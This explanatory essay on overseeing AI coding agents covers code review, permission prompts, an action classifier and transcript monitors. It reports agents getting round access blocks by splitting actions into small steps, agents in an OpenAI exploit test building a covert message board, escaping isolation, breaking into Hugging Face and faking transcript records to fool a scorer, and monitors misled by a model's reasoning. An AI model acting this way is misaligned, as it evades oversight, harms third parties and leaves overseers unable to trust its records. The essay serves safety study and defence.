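Hidden tests still can't show whether a project's maintainers would want a change. METR (2026) asked four maintainers of three open-source projects to review 296 changes by AI agents, nearly all of which had passed the automated tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each change. They also reviewed human-written changes that the projects had merged years earlier, and accepted only 68%. After adjusting for this strictness, METR found that the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests.

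Some of the rejected changes worked but were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke different parts of the program or didn't fix the reported problem at all. The comparison puts the agents at a disadvantage because they had one attempt each, while a human contributor would normally read the reviewer's comments and try again. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and its main improvement over Opus 4 was in code quality, so later models may do better.

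The tests in this study came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that OpenAI has since stopped using. OpenAI found that every leading model it tested had seen some of the problems in training and could reproduce the original human fix, or details of the task, from memory. A model that remembers the fix can pass a test whose requirements the task description never mentions. It would have no remembered fix to rely on when working on a company's private code.

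Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0*, a benchmark published on October 27, 2026, uses maintainers' judgement to score code changes. More than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks from projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. Their criteria cover whether the change works, whether its design suits the existing code, and whether it respects wishes not stated in the request. A change that fails any blocking criterion scores zero. The other criteria contribute to a weighted score.

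One group of criteria tests what Cognition calls thoroughness. For example, if a request describes a bug in one part of the program and a neighbouring part has the same bug, a thorough agent fixes both. The ticket company's apostrophe bug is an example if the payment code also mishandles names.

Opus 5.5 had the best score in October, 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 42.8% and Grok 4.7 with 28.6%. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the best in the comparison Anthropic published with *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). This score is not the share of changes that maintainers would merge. A change can meet every blocking criterion and still lose points elsewhere, so the share that meets them all may be higher. But the best public model still falls well short on changes that require it to infer what the maintainers want, and a reviewer has to identify the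 changes that fall short.

### Sixty changes a day

Suppose each of the ticket company's five reviewers reads six changes a day, spending 40 minutes on each change. This takes four hours and leaves half the day for other work. The company then gives its programmers better agents, and the total number of changes doubles from 30 to 60 a day.

If the reviewers keep to 40 minutes, 30 changes a day go unread. After ten working days, the backlog is 300, and a change submitted that evening will wait another ten working days for review. The code it was written for keeps changing during that wait, so the change may no longer fit by the time someone reads it.

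The reviewers could instead spend 20 minutes on each change and have no backlog. Suppose one change in ten has a serious fault, and reviewers catch 80% of these faults in 40 minutes but only 60% in 20. The last column shows what happens if the better agents also make half as many mistakes.

| | 30 changes, 40 minutes each | 60 changes, 20 minutes each | 60 changes, 20 minutes each, half the fault rate |
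|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty changes a day | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Share that reviewers catch | 80% | 60% | 60% |
| Faulty changes merged a day | 0.6 | 2.4 | 1.2 |

With twice the volume and half the reading time, four times as many faults get through. Even if the agent makes mistakes half as often, twice as many get through as before. To get back to 0.6 a day, the fault rate would have to fall from 10% to 2.5%. A model could well improve that much, which would give the company twice the output at no greater risk. But the backlog is easier to see than the extra faults, so a company under pressure to clear it is likely to cut the reading time before it knows whether the agents have improved enough.

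In the same 20 hours of reading a day, the reviewers could instead spend 40 minutes on each of the 20 riskiest changes, such as those that affect payments, and 10 minutes on each of the other 40. But the apostrophe fix was a single line in a function that saves names, so they would probably have spent only 10 minutes on it.

Reviewers also learn less about the system when they hurry. Someone who spends 40 minutes on a change learns how that part of the system works, and can use this knowledge when it fails. A team that approves changes after a glance may end up with a working system that none of them could repair without an agent. The team can't rely on the agent to remember why it wrote the code that way, as a colleague might, because its reasons are recorded only in a transcript, if the company kept one.

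### SQLite takes the bug reports and refuses the code

In May 2026, the developers of SQLite, a database engine built into most phones and web browsers, added a file of instructions for agents to their code base. They wrote that SQLite "does not accept agentic code" but will accept bug reports from agents if the reports include a reproducible test case (quoted in Willison, 2026). An agent may also attach a possible fix to document the problem. The developers will read a short, clear pull request as a demonstration, but they write the actual change themselves.

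A reproducible test case takes the maintainers much less work than contributed code. A developer can run the test, see whether SQLite gives the wrong answer, and discard the report if it doesn't. If the developers merged the agent's code, they would have to understand it and maintain it for as long as SQLite exists. By rewriting each fix, they make sure that at least one person on the team knows how it works. They also have a legal reason to rewrite fixes, because the project requires paperwork placing any contributed code in the public domain.

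Bug reports can also overwhelm a project. Five days before the new file appeared, SQLite opened a separate forum for bug reports because of what it called an "avalanche" of AI-generated ones, many of low quality. SQLite (2026) directed all machine-generated reports there, including those from older automated tools, so that ordinary users wouldn't have to sort through them.

The bug reports were still useful. According to Voss, a programmer with a personal blog, SQLite followed its April release with three patch releases after a rush of AI-aided bug reports. One of the three mostly fixed bugs that AI had found. The rush had subsided by August.

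Few companies could copy the whole policy. SQLite's developers can write every fix by hand because they make relatively few changes, while the ticket company bought its agents to produce code faster. The company could still require a reproducible test with every fix, and stop an agent from opening a new pull request while five of its earlier ones are waiting.

### Replacing the human reader

Programmers already run machine code that hardly anyone reads, because the compilers that produce it have proved trustworthy. Perhaps people will also come to run an agent's code without reading it, and check it with AI reviewers, stronger tests and formal proof.

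The comparison with compilers fails because an AI agent's instructions are less exact than a compiler's input. A programming language has exact rules, which determine whether a compiler translated a program correctly. An instruction such as "Fix the apostrophe bug" leaves most of the job unstated, so two competent programmers could disagree about whether a given change does what was asked. Each of the proposed replacements deals with part of this problem.

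AI review is the most promising method for everyday work. The AI reviewer in Ghosh's study, Sonnet 5.5, caught all 55 cheats, including those by other copies of Sonnet, and flagged only 5 of 202 honest solutions. Fixed rules that searched the agents' recorded actions and code caught 27 of the cheats. But these cheats were easy to see, and the programs were short. In 2025, Zhong and colleagues found that AI reviewers caught 86% to 89% of cheats on short algorithm problems but only 42% to 65% on larger tasks from real projects. Current models may do better on large changes, where human reviewers most need help.

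AI reviewers also find faults that people and tests have missed. Voss describes an agent that found an error in SQLite by reading a function. The project's tests had run every branch of that function thousands of times, and Google had tested the same code with random inputs for 150 hours of computing time and found nothing. While Cognition was preparing *FrontierCode 2.0*, its automated checks found a security hole in code that an open-source project had already merged.

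A clean AI review means that a capable model read the code and found nothing wrong. It would probably have flagged the missing apostrophes, but it could not have accounted for the finance team's needs unless someone had mentioned them.

Tests give firmer evidence, but only that the program gives the right answer in the cases somebody thought to try. Zhong and colleagues found that hiding the tests from agents reduced cheating almost to zero, but the agents also solved fewer ordinary tasks because they lost the feedback. Letting agents read the tests but not change them preserved most of the benefit of feedback, though it didn't stop them from writing special cases to pass the tests.

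Formal proof covers every possible input. A programmer writes a precise specification, such as that the deletion program never removes a customer with an open refund, and a proof checker confirms that the code always obeys it. Such proofs used to take experts so long that few companies attempted them. That is changing quickly. Anthropic reports that its newest models put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form a computer can check in 30 hours.

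But a proof shows only that code meets its specification, which may leave out something important. The ticket company's deletion program could provably obey the refund rule and still delete the record of the customer with the disputed charge. A proof also wouldn't show that the next programmer could change the code safely. Leaving all the maintenance to agents might not solve this, because the results on large programs in *SpecBench* suggest that agents also struggle with programs whose parts fit together badly.

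Proof does reduce how much people have to read. The deletion program might run to 5,000 lines, while its specification fits on a page. The manager could read that page and ask why it doesn't mention customers the company still owes money.

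## Approving each action, by a person or by a classifier

Even a perfect review of the finished code would miss some of an agent's actions, such as emptying a database table while testing a fix. The usual protection against such actions is the permission prompt. Before the agent runs a command, edits a file or connects to the internet, the harness pauses it until a person allows or denies that action.

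An approval prompt is firmer than an instruction because the harness makes the agent wait for an answer. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher whose agent began deleting messages from her real inbox even though she had told it to "confirm before acting".

### What a prompt requires of the person

A permission prompt works only if the person reads it, can judge the action from what it shows, and has time to refuse.

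Many people don't read permission requests closely. Salerno, Gao and colleagues surveyed software practitioners for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), and 107 of them answered questions about permissions. Only 47.7% said they read requests carefully, while 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% approve by default. A third admitted they had become less careful over time, and the true share is probably higher.

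Even someone who reads the prompt may not be able to tell whether an action is safe. For example, the safety of running a script called "cleanup" depends on what the script contains, which database it connects to and what the manager asked for, and the prompt may not show any of this. Anthropic warns that as agents write more ambitious commands, it gets harder to notice when they go off track. It doesn't expect office workers without technical training to judge such commands at all.

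People use agents to save time, so they may not want to review each action slowly, even though the agent waits and they can in principle take as long as they like. One person Salerno and colleagues interviewed complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Vorwerck writes in *Running auto mode in production* (2026) that reviewing every command becomes the bottleneck once sessions last for hours or run in parallel.

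Developers who review agents' code carefully are not much more careful when approving agents' actions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agents' code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference too small to be reliable. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve actions without close review (70% compared with 43%), and most of that gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how much people used agents. The respondents were volunteers describing their own habits, but they had little reason to make themselves look careless.

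### Why people miss the rare bad request

Engineers met this problem in factories and cockpits long before AI agents existed. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) observed that designers install an automatic system because it does a job better than a person, then ask a person to check that it is working properly. Citing experiments from 1950, she wrote that even a highly motivated person can't keep watching for more than about half an hour when very little happens. She concluded that monitoring for unlikely faults was "humanly impossible" and had to be done by an automatic alarm. Plants traditionally tried to keep operators attentive by making them fill in a log, but she noted that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

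Clicking "approve" is much like filling in that log. The half-hour limit doesn't carry over directly, because a prompt interrupts the person and requires an answer, while a dial does neither. Research on security warnings is a closer match. Wu and colleagues summarise it as showing that people pay less attention to a warning the more often they see it. People also monitor automation less closely when they are busy with something else, as programmers usually are while an agent runs in the background.

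This problem is worse when dangerous prompts are rare. If one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, someone who approves everything without looking is right 999 times out of 1,000. Someone who spends ten seconds reading each prompt would read for nearly three hours, on average, per dangerous prompt. A better agent makes dangerous prompts even rarer, so the person has less reason to expect one. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a later reassessment of Bainbridge's paper, found that the ironies remained even though technology had become faster and more reliable.

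### The experiment with 1,053 testers

The 97% approval rate among Claude Code users is weak evidence of how many dangerous prompts they miss. OpenAI's automated reviewer approves an even larger share of the actions it reviews, around 99%, according to *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026).

In August 2026, Anthropic published a more direct test. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a specially built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed. Anthropic gave the same commands to the action classifier that Claude Code uses in place of a person.

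The testers refused 143 of the commands (13.6%) and the classifier blocked 937 (89%).

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Fatigue can't explain why testers missed so many even early on. They may not have expected anything dangerous, not understood the command, or not cared much about a test environment.

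The table also shows that these testers would have added little as a second check. They refused only six of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, or about 5%, compared with 15% of the commands it blocked. This suggests that the classifier's misses were also harder for people to spot.

In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers on safety-critical systems, where a failure could hurt someone or halt operations, reported approving six of the seven types of action without close review more often than other developers did. This gives some reason to doubt that the testers, who weren't working on their own projects, would have looked harder if their own databases had been at risk.

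People can do much better than 13.6% under other conditions. Yan asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. Those who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these extra actions. They saw few prompts, the descriptions were in plain language, and bad requests were common. The two results aren't directly comparable, because some of Yan's extra actions were arguably helpful, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight, which most people allowed.

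Yan's study also shows that people can approve actions that go too far. In a second group, a model approved eight routine actions by itself and referred the other ten to people, including all seven that went too far. People approved those seven 46% of the time.

Anthropic was testing its own product. The detection rate also means little without a false-alarm rate, since a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. In a test of an earlier version on 10,000 tool calls by Anthropic's staff, the classifier wrongly blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions. Willison agreed that constantly asking people to approve actions doesn't work, but he pointed out that the classifier still missed 11% and asked for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims.

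### How automatic mode works

According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, interactive Claude Code terminal sessions now normally start in automatic mode on every plan, so the classifier handles most of the approval requests that used to go to the user.

The classifier skips reading and searching because they change nothing, and edits to files inside the project because a programmer can review and undo them later. It checks most shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services, changes to files outside the project and the launch of subagents.

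Anthropic built the classifier in two stages. A quick first stage gives only a yes-or-no answer and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, a second stage reasons about the action before deciding. In Anthropic's early tests, the second stage cut the share of harmless actions wrongly blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%. But it also raised the share of harmful actions missed from 6.6% to 17%, on a small set of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped.

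In that design, the classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its actions. This prevents the agent from talking the classifier into a bad decision. But when the agent uses an account number that the user never mentioned, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked it up or made it up.

Anthropic counts an action as authorised only if the user's message describes it directly and specifically. At the ticket company, "delete every account with no purchase for five years" would authorise the deletions, but "tidy up the customer database" would not. The classifier should also stop an agent from using a colleague's password. Anthropic examined the dangerous actions that the classifier had missed and found that, in most cases, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as having the user's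 consent.

After a block, the run normally continues, and the agent is told to find a safer way and not to work around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. If there is no one to ask, the harness ends the run. Users can also list actions that must always prompt them, and organisations can ban some actions outright.

Other companies have built similar systems. OpenAI's *Auto-review* keeps its coding agent under the same restrictions and changes only who decides on the agent's requests to go beyond them. The coding company Cursor lets its classifier open files to check what a script would do. Gomes and McPeak, in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, report that this classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews and that about 7% of chats involve at least one interruption for the user.

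A good reason to send a block back to the agent first is that a person who had to rule on every block would see almost nothing but false alarms. In the earlier example, fifty agents attempt 20,000 actions a day, two of them harmful. If the rates from Anthropic's tests held, the classifier would let through about one harmful action every four or five days, while people as inattentive as the testers would stop only about one every four days. But the classifier would also wrongly block about 80 harmless actions a day, or 45 for each harmful action it blocked. A person reviewing all of these would soon have the same reason to click "approve" as before.

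### Real sessions, planted attacks and harm in small steps

The testers' results come from a staged task, so Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026. It used a model to grade the harm in sessions that its safety systems had already flagged and whose users had agreed to such use of their data. The agent did something seriously harmful that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in automatic mode.

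This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work. The percentages also depend on what the safety systems flag. If they flagged more trivial problems in automatic mode, its percentage would look better even if the agents did just as much harm.

Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for safety, spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. Anthropic used some of the results to improve the classifier, and Apollo then retested it, partly on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On the unseen attacks, the improved classifier caught about half of those the original version had missed and missed about 2% of those the original had caught, so the improvement was more than memorisation. These attacks were more malicious than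 anything Claude would do unprompted, so 7% isn't the miss rate for ordinary work.

An early version of the classifier did much worse in an outside test. In *Measuring the Permission Gate* (2026), Ji, Li and colleagues gave agents tasks in which the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope was not. The classifier missed most of the actions that exceeded that scope, even among those it examined. The researchers chose ambiguous tasks deliberately and don't regard their result as contradicting Anthropic's figures, but ambiguous requests such as "clean up the old files" are ordinary. Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) still lists what it means for a user to authorise an action as an open question.

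These tests provide little evidence about harm that builds up through many acceptable actions. Suppose the ticket company lets its agents adjust prices to match demand, and they raise the price of one concert by 2% fifty times in a night. Each rise looks fine, but a £40 ticket now costs £108. A classifier that reads all fifty tool calls could detect the pattern. If five subagents each made ten of the rises, a classifier that reads only one subagent's calls could detect only a 22% increase.

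### The person's new position

Better models made approval by a classifier possible, and it is very probably an improvement for someone who was clicking through prompts. Before the change, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks bypassed. Anthropic concedes that automatic mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reads every command carefully, and it still recommends personal review of high-stakes changes to live systems. The classifier's improvement in Apollo's tests came mainly from giving it more information about the systems it was protecting, rather than from greater capability.

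In automatic mode, the person no longer sees most commands. *Permission modes* states that the mode also nudges Claude to keep working without asking clarifying questions. Among business customers, users of automatic mode submit about 25% more pull requests, which then need reviewers.

After three blocks, the classifier hands control to a person, who has to take over at a difficult moment with little idea of what has happened so far. Bainbridge described operators who came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. She thought the most successful automated systems, in which people rarely need to step in, might need the most investment in training those people. She also asked who notices when the alarm system itself stops working. A company could check its classifier by planting harmless test commands, but somebody has to remember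 to do it.

### Plans, steps and results

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of single actions. In plan mode, the agent normally can't edit the code until the user approves its plan. The user can also rewrite the plan or send it back with comments.

The 39% suggests that people think about plans. A plan arrives once, before the agent has changed anything, and describes the work in terms the person can compare with what they wanted. The figure doesn't show that people catch 13 times as much danger, because someone may reject a plan when they prefer another design, and nobody in Anthropic's study planted a dangerous step in a plan.

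For the deletion job, a plan might have included the line "Remove customers with no purchase for two years," and the manager could have immediately corrected two years to five. The same mistake would be hard to see in a prompt to run a deletion script, and even harder in the 4,000th identical request. But a plan can't cover what the agent discovers later, such as the 60 email addresses that didn't match any payment record.

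Someone reviewing the result would find those 60 deletions if they compared the mailing list with its backup. More than half of the practitioners surveyed by Salerno and colleagues said they check the agent's work after it finishes. This takes far less attention than approving every step. It is enough when the company can undo the damage, but it comes too late if the agent has emailed the customer list to a stranger.

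Reviewing single steps is therefore most useful for the few steps that nobody can undo. Developers want roughly the same thing. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% wanted agents to check in before changing critical, live or security-sensitive code. The ticket company could have the manager approve the plan, let the classifier handle routine commands, and always require a person's approval for the final deletion. The manager would then get one prompt that evening instead of hundreds, and that prompt could show the number of accounts, the five-year cutoff and whether a backup exists.

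## Monitoring after the fact: what it catches, misses and finds late

Suppose the manager approves the final deletion at 6 p.m. and goes home. At 2 a.m., a subagent emails the list of deleted customers to an outside address, and the action classifier lets it through. The company can still find out, but only if a person or an automated monitor reads the transcript.

A monitor, usually a language model, does this reading. It receives the transcript of a run and a description of what to look for. For this run, it might flag the agent for sending customer data outside the company, label the case a data leak, and rate its severity 4 out of 5. A program then passes every case above a chosen severity to a person, who reads the relevant part of the transcript and either dismisses the flag or starts an investigation.

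The action classifier has to decide within moments whether one action may go ahead, while a monitor can read the whole run first and could, for example, add up the fifty small rises in the ticket price. A false alarm takes up a reader's time but doesn't hold up the agent. But a monitor prevents nothing by itself. If it flags the email at 2:30 and someone reads the flag at nine, a stranger has already had the list for seven hours. The company can still keep the agent from sending another email the next night.

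Monitors can also look for patterns across runs. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic has caught several attacks made through stolen accounts only by examining many requests over time. This is one reason the company is moving to keep data from its most capable models for 30 days.

### What OpenAI found among its own coding agents

In March 2026, OpenAI described how it monitors the coding agents its staff use. These agents can read the code and documents behind some of the company's safeguards, and sometimes try to change them. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) explains that the monitor is another OpenAI model, GPT-5.4 Thinking. It reads the whole conversation, including the agent's written reasoning, its tool calls and their results. Within 30 minutes of the end of a session, it assigns a category and a severity and alerts staff to suspicious cases.

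Over five months, the monitor reviewed tens of millions of runs. Less than 0.1% of traffic was outside its coverage, mostly from custom or local setups. No real conversation triggered the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for behaviour such as coherent scheming. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate alerts, many because staff were testing the system.

The main finding was that agents were too eager to finish the task. One agent got an "Access is denied" error and tried several ways around it, including splitting a suspicious action into small steps that each looked harmless, before switching to a permitted method. OpenAI discovered that its instructions had encouraged this behaviour and rewrote them, which made such cases rarer but didn't eliminate them. Although the monitor acted only afterwards, it led OpenAI to a cause it could fix.

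The monitor also flagged every case that employees had reported separately, and others nobody had reported. That is encouraging, but employees probably report the cases that are easiest to notice. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not confidently measure how many cases the monitor misses in real traffic. The monitor scored perfectly on a test with planted sabotage, but OpenAI considers that test easier than real work. The absence of top-level alerts could therefore mean either that there were no such cases or that the monitor missed them.

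### A hundred serious cases in ten million runs

Even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms when serious cases are rare. Suppose 100 of a company's ten million runs contain something serious. The monitor catches 93% of these and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless runs. It misses 7 serious cases and raises about 10,000 flags, only 93 of them correct. At ten minutes per flag, one person would need about a year to review them all.

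With ten times as many runs, the monitor misses ten times as many serious cases and raises ten times as many flags. If better agents caused 10 serious cases instead of 100, the company would be much safer, but people would still receive about 10,000 flags, of which 9 would be real.

People who see many false alarms may start to dismiss the real ones. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes such a case, in which automated monitors flagged faulty training tasks. Reviewers dismissed some correct flags as false positives, so faulty tasks stayed in use longer than they should have.

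Companies can add a second filter before anything reaches a person. Anthropic's filter cuts false positives by a factor of about 185, according to thezvi, and staff then read roughly 50 runs a week. But in two cases, the filter also discarded most of the true positives. The last row of the table shows the example with a filter that cuts false positives by the same factor and loses 60% of the true positives.

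| | Flags people read | Real cases among them | Serious cases missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million runs | about 10,100 | 93 | 7 |
| 100 million runs | about 101,000 | 930 | 70 |
| 10 million runs, second filter | about 91 | 37 | 63 |

The filter cuts the reading from a year to two days, and two in five flags are now real. The queue would be far more manageable, but the company would miss nine times as many serious cases, and reviewers couldn't tell that from the queue alone.

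### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's monitoring failed in the summer of 2026, while the company was running ExploitGym, a test of whether agents can find and exploit security flaws. The agents were supposed to be cut off from the internet and from one another, but they could reach an internal store of software packages. From May onwards, agents used this store to exchange messages and reach the internet. Between July 11 and 13, they broke into Hugging Face.

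OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published in August, shows that its staff had several earlier warnings.

| Date | What people at OpenAI learned | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| About May 26 | A team saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet against the rules | The report mentions no response |
| June 27 | A security alert led to an ExploitGym run that was using the package store as a message board | On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop |
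| July 5 | The store had crashed, and agents had gained administrator control of it | Staff took it offline and rebuilt it, and tests resumed on July 7 |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announced a break-in | OpenAI asked the next day, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| July 19 | An alert showed unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems | Staff stopped the tests and linked the agents to the break-in on July 20 |

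The message board began when an agent could not finish a training task because a file was missing. On May 12, it left a note in the store: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes the next day and started leaving their own.

The June 27 alert was the clearest missed opportunity, because the staff who investigated it identified the message board. They may have struggled to recognise the board as a problem, since the agents' job in this test was to hack. Stopping that one run might not have prevented the July attack, which came from later runs, but a proper investigation could have uncovered what the agents had learned to do.

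According to OpenAI, what these staff knew had not reached the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents, who were still unaware in early July of the message board and its significance. The company therefore fixed the package store flaws the agents had used and restarted the tests. Some of the agents ran on a research model that had trained while the board existed. By July 8, agents had found another way onto the internet and set up a new board.

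Hugging Face detected the attack first. According to The Decoder, it had already contacted the FBI when OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible, and it later counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. The alert on July 19 came from separate activity inside OpenAI. While investigating it, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face passwords among the agents' files and told Hugging Face, which replied that it had already changed two of them after the break-in. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) describes OpenAI's monitoring as inadequate. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

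The monitoring programme that OpenAI had described in March could not have helped much, because its near-complete coverage applied only to staff's use of coding agents, not to research workloads such as this test. OpenAI calculates that its current monitoring, which also covers training and testing, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI had already studied the case when it made this calculation, but the result is plausible because the agents wrote openly in their reasoning about what they were doing.

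OpenAI also now pages staff at any hour about the most severe alerts and expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In June, the run continued even though staff had confirmed that something odd was happening.

The test lacked protections that OpenAI's customers have. The company found that its automatic reviewer for coding agents would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it checked. The incident is therefore weaker evidence about ordinary products than about research systems, where OpenAI relied on isolation in place of other safeguards.

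### What the outside investigators found

Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents used the message board, exchanging over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agreed scope did not include OpenAI's detection and response, so the history of missed warnings relies on the company's own account.

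Wijk and colleagues found that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the automatic scorer worked. The agents had already found a way to produce answers that would pass, but they wrongly believed the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating. Early reports had described the attack as an attempt to steal the test answers.

That belief gave them a reason to tamper with the transcripts. In about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined, agents had faked the record of at least one action, so the transcript showed a different command from the one that ran. Every fake they found was a small, obvious test, but they could not rule out more convincing fakes. OpenAI states that no attempt it observed altered the logs that ultimately reach its scorers or monitors. The two findings may concern different logs. If agents could alter the log a monitor reads,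 the monitor might miss a harmful run.

### Anthropic's search through 481 million transcripts

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic started with about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests in which it thought Claude might have had internet access, and found three break-ins. To report quickly, it had relied on an AI agent for the search, and the agent missed a set of transcripts from other tests with internet access. Staff found the missed transcripts in August while gathering material for METR. They contained a fourth break-in, from January.

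Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and subagent logs. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents but no others as serious.

Finding all four known cases is a useful check on the search, but a search that caught only half of such incidents would still find all four one time in 16. Anthropic also already knew what these incidents looked like when it ran the search. The result is good evidence that break-ins like these were very rare, but weaker evidence that no others remain undiscovered.

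The incidents went unnoticed for so long partly because Anthropic mostly checked its tests by having a model review a sample of transcripts afterwards. In its first report on the incidents, in July, Anthropic acknowledged that monitoring the test logs in real time would have helped it find the problem sooner. The company's August Risk Report gives the sampling rates for its internal use of Claude.

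| Internal traffic | Share monitored |
|---|---|
| Responses with extended reasoning, from the most common agent harnesses | 100% |
| Other responses with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | 5% |
| Potentially consequential tool calls from the most common coding harnesses | 25% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | 0.2% |
| All other traffic | 0.02%, not consistently |

Ai.rud.is places the cybersecurity incidents in the group sampled at 0.2%. Sampling at that rate can show how often a common problem occurs, but it is a poor way to find a rare one. If 100 serious cases each had a 0.2% chance of being sampled, there would be only about an 18% chance that the sample included any of them.

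This sampling did not cover the subagents that deleted jobs at Anthropic or the employee whose agent started them. Anthropic's later monitoring covers most internal agent use, but the Risk Report said it did not yet cover some employees and some work on Anthropic's most sensitive computers. The report also said there were simple ways to switch the monitoring off, but the public version omits the details. A METR staff member spent three weeks trying to defeat the system and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has fixed.

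Monitoring can also fail without anyone noticing, as Bainbridge warned about alarm systems in factories. From May 2025 to April 2026, a setting on the accounts of Anthropic's outside contractors disabled both the filters for dangerous biology and the record of what those filters would have flagged, so there was nothing to review. The gap covered about 133 million exchanges. Anthropic later searched the transcripts it still had and found no evidence of worrying misuse. These were people's conversations rather than agents' runs, but a company could stop monitoring its agents without noticing in the same way.

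### Whether monitoring keeps pace with stronger models

Stronger models clearly help with reading transcripts. No human team could have read 481 million of them. Wijk and colleagues studied 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. They used about $400,000 worth of AI analysis in six days and doubt they could have finished their investigation in that time without it. Developers can also upgrade their monitors whenever they upgrade their agents.

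A monitor may share the faults of the agent it is checking. Wijk and colleagues relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They found it often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. They saw no sign that it was lying to them, but weren't confident they would have noticed. They believe a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of its errors.

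Anthropic had a similar problem when it tested new monitors on its own incidents. Monitors that read the agents' reasoning caught the other break-ins but missed the one by Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning led them to conclude that everything was simulated and harmless. A monitor that doesn't read the reasoning avoids this error but lacks the clearest evidence of what an agent intends. The classifier in Claude Code, which does not read the agent's explanations, would have blocked two of the three main incidents. A company could use both kinds of monitor and investigate whenever they disagree.

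A model's reasoning is also useful to monitors only as long as it reflects what the model is doing. If training rewards a model partly for how its reasoning looks, the model can learn to leave out whatever lowers its score. Anthropic tries not to reward reasoning this way but has repeatedly done so by accident. According to thezvi, the reasoning influenced the reward in at least 0.2% of training episodes for Opus 4.6, 2.7% for Mythos 5 and 5.1% for Mythos Preview. Anthropic believes this made Mythos Preview substantially harder to monitor. Both companies are now extending monitors to training, which creates the same danger if developers use the alerts to decide what to reward. Anthropic says it designed its new training monitor to avoid teaching models to evade it.

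*Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) studies how well a weaker AI can oversee a stronger one. It treats oversight as a contest and rates each side as in chess, where a player rated 400 points higher should score about 91%. With a 400-point gap in general ability and the best chain of intermediate overseers the researchers could calculate, oversight succeeded about 52% of the time in a debate game, but only about 10% of the time when the overseer had to find a flaw deliberately hidden in code. The rates fell further as the gap grew.

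Those contests assume that the stronger model is trying to beat its overseer. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to fool an automatic scorer, but they wrote out their plans in their reasoning, which made them much easier to catch than an opponent in those contests. A developer can also close the capability gap by using its strongest model as the monitor. But that monitor is the most likely to share the agent's faults, while an older or different model may be less capable than the agent. OpenAI uses several models, including older ones, to check the same runs.

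### When the reporting deadline starts

Two US states have set deadlines for reporting serious AI incidents. California's SB 53 gives large developers 15 days, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, gives them 72 hours. Both deadlines start when the developer learns of an incident, so a developer that hasn't noticed one has no deadline to meet.

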